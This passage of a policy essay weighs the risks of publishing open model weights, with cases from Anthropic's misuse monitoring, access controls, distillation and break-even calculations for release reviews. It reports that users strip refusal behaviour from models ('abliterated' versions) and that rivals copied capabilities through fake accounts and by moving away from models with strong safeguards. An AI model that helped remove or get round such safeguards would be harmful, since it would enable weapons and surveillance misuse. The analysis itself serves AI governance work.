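None of this shows what anyone intended. Anthropic says it does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names and countries. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company could not distinguish legitimate from illegitimate research and erred on the side of caution. Anthropic notes that thousands of people worked in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, and that most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science. In a programme like that, even an honest answer from a scientist would not reveal the government's aim.

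Anthropic could see conduct, such as hidden locations, a military laboratory or a request for vagueness. In one case outside biology, it also saw a user's purpose become clearer. A researcher in China was using Claude to build software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences, and partway through changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. This was not necessarily a change of intent, because the researcher may have had Taiwan in mind from the start. But if the researcher had been using a downloaded model, its developer would have seen none of this.

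Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it regards as adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. False alarms are therefore a drawback of monitoring customers, and a regulator who blocked a release because of such findings might be blocking it over vaccine research. Anthropic concludes that it should offer advanced biological capabilities only to users whose institutions it has checked.

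The company sells closed models, and outsiders cannot examine its logs, so its account needs independent support. The disclosure is good evidence that closed access lets a developer see customers' present interests and evasive behaviour, but poor evidence that a developer could foresee what a peaceful customer's government will want in five years.

### How far each form of access can be undone

Waiting is valuable only if the developer can still decide later whether to release the weights. The main alternatives to publishing them differ in how much control the developer keeps.

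| Form of access | What the developer can take back | What it cannot take back |
|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Future use by customers it identifies | Software and documents the model has already produced |
| Early access for chosen partners | The partners' access, until publication | What the partners learned |
| Controlled download | The right to use the copy | The copy itself, if the recipient won't delete it |
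| Published weights | Nothing | Every copy |

Even when a developer keeps a model's weights closed, systems built with the model can keep running after the developer cuts off access. Anthropic found that a consultant had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs on the customer's own machines with a local model, so the ban did not affect it.

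Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent example of early access. On 14 August 2026 the company, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

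It then published the weights. In early September, the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, showed 410,074 downloads over the previous month, some of them presumably repeats. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary guardrail with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

Two weeks gave partners time to test the model and defenders time to fix some flaws, but the developer could learn almost nothing about intent in that time. With the 40 peaceful actors in the earlier example, the chance that any turns hostile within a fortnight is about 1.5 per cent. A two-week staged release is a sensible way to check the model, but its developer can't rely on it to check the intentions of the people who will eventually hold the weights.

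According to the model's page, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. In principle, a state that already had GLM-5.2's weights could have made similar gains itself, given enough skill and computing power. Because further training can improve a published model after release, a regulator who tests only the published version may underestimate the loss on bad news. For this reason, Tse and colleagues ask developers to assess the greatest capability that a well-resourced actor could get from a model through further training.

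Tse and colleagues also mention controlled download, in which only approved users get the weights. This would let a hospital or university run the model privately, but the developer's control weakens with each additional copy. If 50 organisations hold the weights and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 40 per cent a year, compared with about 5 per cent for five organisations. A recipient might also turn hostile, and the developer would then have to rely on a contract.

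Thieves can also take a closed developer's weights, though nobody had publicly confirmed a case by the end of 2025. Theft usually does less damage than publication because the thief has a reason to keep the weights secret. The model then reaches one state, perhaps the one the regulator fears, rather than everyone.

Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its files through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of doing this secretly through fake accounts, and attributes more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude over 17 days in June and July 2026 to Zhipu AI. It says Zhipu's researchers also tried to copy the hacking skills of leading American models before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up on Claude Fable because of its stronger safeguards and moved to models with weaker ones. Anthropic competes with these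 companies, so its claims need checking. If they are right, strong safeguards slowed the copying of one model, but some abilities of closed models may still have passed into a model that anyone can now download.

Leaks reduce the value of waiting. Suppose that in the original example there is some chance that the model leaks during the year, with the same later gains and losses as a release. Waiting is then worth 40 minus 20 times that chance, so it still beats releasing now unless a leak is more likely than not. Theft alone probably isn't that likely. For one company acting alone, however, a rival's equally capable open model has much the same effect as a leak, and such models have been arriving within months. Waiting a year would then be worth about 20 to that company, compared with 30 for releasing now. Waiting is most valuable when a government or a group of developers can hold back all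 models of a given ability.

### Controls that remain after publication

Any controls that still work after the weights are published reduce the loss if bad news arrives. In the example, they would have to cut that loss from 100 to 50 for releasing now to do as well as waiting.

Hosting platforms are the most accessible point of control. Tse and colleagues regard them and the businesses that deploy models as the main places left to check who is using a model and how. If a developer decides after release that a model belongs in the red zone, their framework shifts the response to these platforms and businesses. But a platform's rules often don't carry over when somebody modifies a model and uploads it again. CBS News found that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which describes models that users have altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests.

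Computing power is a stronger barrier for now. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter its weights take up about 750 gigabytes, far too much for an ordinary computer. A small group would probably have to rent machines, and the rental company could check its customers and close their accounts. That would restore some of the control a closed developer has. The barrier is already weakening, since by early September the model's page listed 37 compressed versions, which need less memory.

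Export controls, which Khawam expects to work only at the right chokepoints, can reach the chips and the cloud services but not the file.

Together these controls could reduce the expected loss enough to justify releasing a model that mainly helps criminal gangs who have to rent computers. They do much less against a state with its own data centre. If the regulator mainly worries that such a state will turn hostile, she should assume nearly all of the 100 remains.

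## Which arguments from benign intent survive

Whether to publish a strong model's weights depends partly on what capable states and skilled people want. Supporters of release rarely defend an assumption about that directly. It usually sits inside a more familiar argument, and four of these are common:

- The people able to cause mass harm don't want to, and the people who want to aren't able.
- Hostile states already have equivalent tools, so a release adds nothing.
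- Deterrence or international rules restrain the states that could do serious harm.
- Nobody has seen serious misuse of open-weight models.

Each argument from benign intent may hold on the day a model's weights are released. A regulator also needs to know whether it would hold if capable actors changed their aims while the model was still useful to them.

### The able and the willing

The claim that few people are both capable and malicious is more often made in passing than argued in detail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) comes close to making it in a remark about users who lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but immediately adds that highly motivated malicious actors are a concern.

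The claim describes a single day, but published weights last for years. Suppose that 100,000 people could use a model to cause mass deaths, that one person in a million wants to at any given time, and that ability and desire are unrelated. The chance that at least one person has both the ability and the desire today is about 10 per cent. If people keep the desire for two years on average and others take their place, the chance that somebody has both during the next ten years is about 45 per cent. If a release raises the number of able people to a million, the two figures become 63 per cent and over 99 per cent. Skilled people may be less inclined to violence than others, which would lower all of these figures, but some, such as Aum Shinrikyo's scientists, have wanted to cause mass deaths.

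The claim that people willing to cause harm are unable to do so depends on what the model can teach them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes a trial published in March 2026 by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley. Novices who could use several leading AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices who had only internet search. The trial did not test laboratory work, which is where Aum's biologists failed. Willing people without practical training may therefore remain unable for some time, even if many more people become willing. The claim that able people are unwilling holds only while their aims stay the same.

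### States that already have the means

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, makes a careful version of the argument that hostile states don't need the release. Well-resourced actors may get something equivalent anyway, so withholding a model can delay defenders more than attackers. The analyst has to compare these delays separately for each kind of actor.

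A state that has trained an equally good model on its own chips gains almost nothing from released weights, in peace or in war. This argument is about capability, so a change of intent doesn't weaken it. It probably applies to China's state hackers and American open weights.

The argument that releasing weights adds little because hostile states already have equivalent tools fails for a state that is peaceful now and lacks such tools. These states are easy to miss because the usual wording mentions only hostile ones. The argument also requires that a state keep its equivalent tools after turning hostile, and it would probably lose access to any that are foreign services.

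A change of aims would matter most where the assumptions in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* fail. The paper assumes that each actor has a constant chance per unit of time of obtaining a substitute, independent of what happens to other actors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state at peace would take six months on average to get an equivalent model, so withholding the weights would delay it by about six months. If a war led suppliers to cut off its chips and cloud services, the average might rise to five years, and a copy it had already downloaded would be worth far more to it. The paper's model explicitly rules out shared shocks of this kind.

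The model also treats any substitute as adequate, although a state might have a good AI model for hacking and nothing comparable for biology. But it does apply a one-time penalty to open releases because nobody can recall the copies. A regulator could base the size of that penalty on an estimate of how many actors might turn hostile.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, are an example. Zhang reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological know-how, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Those models' weights were already public, so a state that turned hostile later would have had them whatever OpenAI decided. Even so, OpenAI concluded that the release could add some new biological capability. Comparing scores can also miss some uses. Bengio and colleagues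 note that attackers may use open weights to find flaws in similar closed models more easily than they could by running the closed models alone.

### Deterrence and rules

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence when they expect superpowers to restrain one another. The closest thing to an argument from rules is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. It advises developers on how well to protect their weights from theft once a model could help to create new biological weapons. Anthropic writes that the right level of security depends on the strongest plausible attackers "not bound by a credible governance regime enforcing the recommendations for industry-wide safety".

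Zhang quotes the same clause from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) but stops at the word "regime", which makes any treaty sound sufficient. The full clause covers only a regime that enforces the safety measures Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic adds that actors under such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights.

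This is advice about theft, and Anthropic doesn't use it to justify publishing anything. But it illustrates how an exemption based on rules would work. A developer with closed weights can relax its security against a state that obeys the regime and tighten it again if the state leaves. A developer that had published weights on the same condition could do nothing when the state left. Governments can also break rules in secret, as Iran did when it irradiated uranium without telling inspectors.

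Anthropic is stricter about people inside AI companies. Once models can automate AI research, it recommends controls strong enough that even malicious employees with the greatest access, up to and including the chief executive, could not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. Companies presumably trust these people today, so the recommendation does not depend on their present intent.

Deterrence depends on intent too, since an enemy who fears retaliation holds back only while the fear lasts. The victim must also be able to identify the attacker. Tse and colleagues point out that developers cannot trace misuse of openly released models to its source, whereas a closed service may have records that show who was responsible. Publishing weights could therefore weaken the deterrence this argument relies on. The effect is probably smaller when the attacker is a state, because intelligence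 agencies have other ways to identify it.

### A clean record

Özcan and colleagues reject the absence of catastrophes as evidence of safety because nobody systematically tracks open models or evaluates them in advance, so people may discover that a model is dangerous only after somebody has misused it. The July 2026 industry letter calls for protections tied to demonstrated harms, which comes closer to relying on the record. That record includes no catastrophes, but people have already used open models to make fake sexual images and to hack.

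A short period without a catastrophe is weak evidence even about the present. If strong open-weight models had been public for two years without a catastrophe, that would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 1.5 catastrophes a year. In the earlier example of 40 peaceful actors, there is a 45 per cent chance that all of them would still be peaceful after two years.

The record also covers only past models and past actors. Özcan and colleagues observe that the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ greatly in size and shouldn't be judged as one class. Years of harmless use of a small model are therefore little evidence about a much larger one. A longer record would deserve more weight, but it couldn't show how actors would behave in a war that hasn't happened yet.

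### How safety policies describe attackers

Many leading AI companies publish a frontier safety policy, which sets out the dangerous abilities that would lead them to strengthen their safeguards. Zhang collected every description of an attacker from the policies of the twelve developers that had published such a policy by 21 April 2026. The search covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table gives a selection, in Zhang's transcription.

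| Developer | Attacker in the policy | What the wording implies about aims |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "a non-subject matter expert" | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | Nothing |
| Magic | A malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing | Already hostile |
| G42 | "Even a determined actor" | Already determined |
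| OpenAI | "terrorists", "professional hackers" | Hostile by definition |
| Anthropic | Actors outside a credible governance regime | Depends on rules that may lapse |
| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia | No description | Nothing |

Most of the descriptions are about attackers' skill and money. Any aims they mention are fixed, and the extracts include no estimate of how many people or states might later fit the descriptions. Zhang's survey collected only descriptions of attackers, so the policies may discuss motives in passages it left out.

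This matters less for a closed developer because it can revise its decisions about a model after deployment. Anthropic (2026) records in its history of the policy that in March 2025 it added a threshold concerning "moderately resourced state programs". By April 2026 the example was a moderately resourced team with expert support. The July version describes a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic could apply each new description to models already in service, whereas a company that had published its weights could apply it only to models it had not yet released.

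Most of the twelve developers in the survey are better known for closed models. Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as MiniMax and DeepSeek have largely not published descriptions of attackers, although they have the least control over their models after release.

### Why Zhang's taxonomy leaves intent out

Zhang proposes describing every potential attacker by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers:

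- technical sophistication, meaning skill with AI models;
- prior knowledge of the relevant field, such as biology;
- organisational capacity;
- operational infrastructure, such as laboratories and servers;
- financial capacity, from under $1,000 to over $10 million;
- time horizon, from under 24 hours to over six months.

Zhang limits the taxonomy to "the capacities that would be helpful to adversaries", and a wish to do harm isn't a capacity. Zhang gives no separate reason for leaving intent out. The taxonomy is meant to help testers decide how much skill, money and time to give the people or software that stand in for an attacker, and motive would seldom change those choices.

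Zhang's time horizon measures how long an actor pursues a harmful objective, including preparation, so it is not the exception it appears to be. Its tiers draw on 272 American terrorism cases, 98 per cent of which ended within three years, and on how long hackers remain in a network before somebody notices, a median of 14 days in 2025. In both data sets, the measured period starts after the attacker has decided to attack.

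One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised researcher who has graduate training in microbiology, access to a shared university laboratory, less than $1,000 and a plan that has taken several months. Before becoming radicalised, the same person could have had the same training, laboratory access and savings. Five of the six entries would be unchanged, and the time horizon would be blank because the person had no harmful objective.

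The taxonomy is still useful for judging a release when people's intent may change, because it describes capable people without assuming they are enemies. A reviewer who looked for everyone matching those five entries would find many peaceful microbiologists, and could then ask how many might be radicalised while the model was still useful. Zhang hasn't tested whether the taxonomy improves evaluations.

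### Four dimensions and four types of actor

In Concordia AI and Zhipu AI's November 2026 framework for open-weight developers, Tse and colleagues judge a release on four dimensions. The deployment environment is where and under what rules people use the model, and the threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm. Enabling capability is the most the model could do after further training. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge this as a whole, without testing each dimension separately.

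Intent would belong under the threat source, which includes malicious users and adversaries. But to set thresholds, the framework sorts actors by resources:

- Ordinary users run the model as it is or use bypass tools that others have published.
- Skilled developers can modify it on a single server.
- Professional teams can retrain it fully and build complex systems around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to those of an AI developer.

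These types still apply if an actor's aims change, since a state with a large data centre is well-resourced before and after a coup. But the framework doesn't cover how many actors of each type would use the model to do harm, on the release date or later.

Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider a distribution of the modified versions that other people could make from a model, because the developer loses control of its copies. That loss of control is also a reason to consider a distribution of aims.

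Resilience is judged at the time of release. It can improve afterwards, but it can also fall if a war damages hospitals or a government cuts its cyber defence budget. A war could weaken a country's defences while turning holders of the weights against that country. The framework tells developers to test a model again after changes to its training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. A change of government in a country that holds the weights doesn't trigger a new test, and once the weights are published, a new test could inform only decisions other than that release.

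### A review that includes an intent distribution

Neither Zhang nor Tse and colleagues propose a release review that estimates how aims might change. The outline below is untested and is inferred from their work and the evidence on states and small groups.

| Part of the review | What the reviewer records |
|---|---|
| Harm and window | One harm at a time, and how long the model is likely to help with it |
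| Capable actors | Everyone able to use the model for that harm, friendly or not, described by Zhang's attributes |
| Uplift | What each kind of actor would gain beyond the tools it would keep after losing foreign services |
| Intent distribution | A range for the probability that each kind of actor attempts the harm during the window, with the evidence for it |
| Shared causes | Events such as a war that could turn many actors hostile together |
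| Remaining controls | Chips, hosting sites and defences that would still work after release |
| Decision | The expected harm, the benefits, and the probability of hostile intent at which the decision would change |

The last entry is the most useful because the reviewer can calculate it before estimating anyone's intent. For one kind of actor, the break-even probability is

benefit ÷ (number of actors × added chance of success × damage)

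Suppose a release would save 500 lives, perhaps through better medical software. In the earlier example of ten states, an attack would kill a million people and the model added 2 percentage points to each state's chance of success. If all ten states attempted an attack, the model would therefore add 200,000 expected deaths. The release breaks even if each state has a 0.25 per cent chance of making an attempt (500 ÷ 200,000). The earlier illustrative figure for the chance that a state would release a pandemic virus was 0.01 per cent, 25 times lower, so the risk from states alone would not justify refusing the release.

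Suppose that 100,000 people with some laboratory training could also use the model, and that it would raise each one's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. The break-even probability that any one of them would make an attempt is one in 200,000. She should approve the release if one in a million would, since it would then cause 100 expected deaths, and refuse if one in 100,000 would, since it would then cause 1,000.

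### Invented probabilities

Critics can object that the probabilities in such a review are invented, and that calculating with them makes a guess look like a measurement. This objection matters little for the ten states, because the reviewer could be wrong by a factor of 20 without changing the decision. It is serious for the 100,000 individuals, because the decision changes within a range of probabilities that no existing data can narrow.

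In that case, better testing can partly make up for ignorance about intent. If trials showed that the model raised an individual's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.1, the break-even probability would rise to one in 20,000. The reviewer might then be confident that the true probability was lower. Measuring uplift is difficult, but researchers can do it now in trials with volunteers, whereas they can't yet measure what people will want in 2030.

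A reviewer who wants a particular answer can still choose her probabilities to get it. To address a similar problem with attacker profiles, Zhang suggests that developers fix the profiles before running their tests, as medical researchers register their plans before a trial, and that outside auditors check that they kept to them. The same rule could cover estimates of intent. Governments might resist publishing the chance that a named ally becomes an enemy, so a public review would probably have to use groups, such as long-established democracies, and put the names in a confidential annex.

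### Tiers that include everyone

The other objection is that a review that considers every capable actor would rule out almost every release. Tse and colleagues observe that a single open release reaches all four types of actor and that the developer cannot exclude any of them. The list of capable actors for a strong model would therefore include most governments, many universities and thousands of companies.

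The objection would be right if the reviewer assumed that all of them were hostile. Anthropic recommends something close to this for models that can automate AI research, saying developers should show that no users, including those backed by leading states, become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A closed developer can try to meet that standard by monitoring and refusing requests, but an open-weight developer could meet it only if the model itself added little to that risk, so the weights of few such models could ever be published.

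An intent distribution is less restrictive because it gives most actors a very low probability of intending harm. Precise actor profiles can also make an assessment less restrictive. Zhang contrasts the radicalised microbiologist with a criminal group of five that has better AI skills, more money and a plan lasting days. Both might count as "moderately capable", but the microbiologist lacks help with planning and the criminals lack knowledge of their target. A model that is good at researching targets and poor at planning experiments would make the criminals more dangerous but add very little to the danger from the microbiologist. The reviewer could leave laboratory scientists out of her calculation for that model, however many there were.

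The objection remains partly valid for models that give many people real help with pathogens. With 100,000 capable people and a possible death toll in the millions, even a tiny probability of hostile intent can outweigh substantial benefits. A review of this kind would probably refuse such models until defences improved, even if every capable person seemed peaceful at the time.
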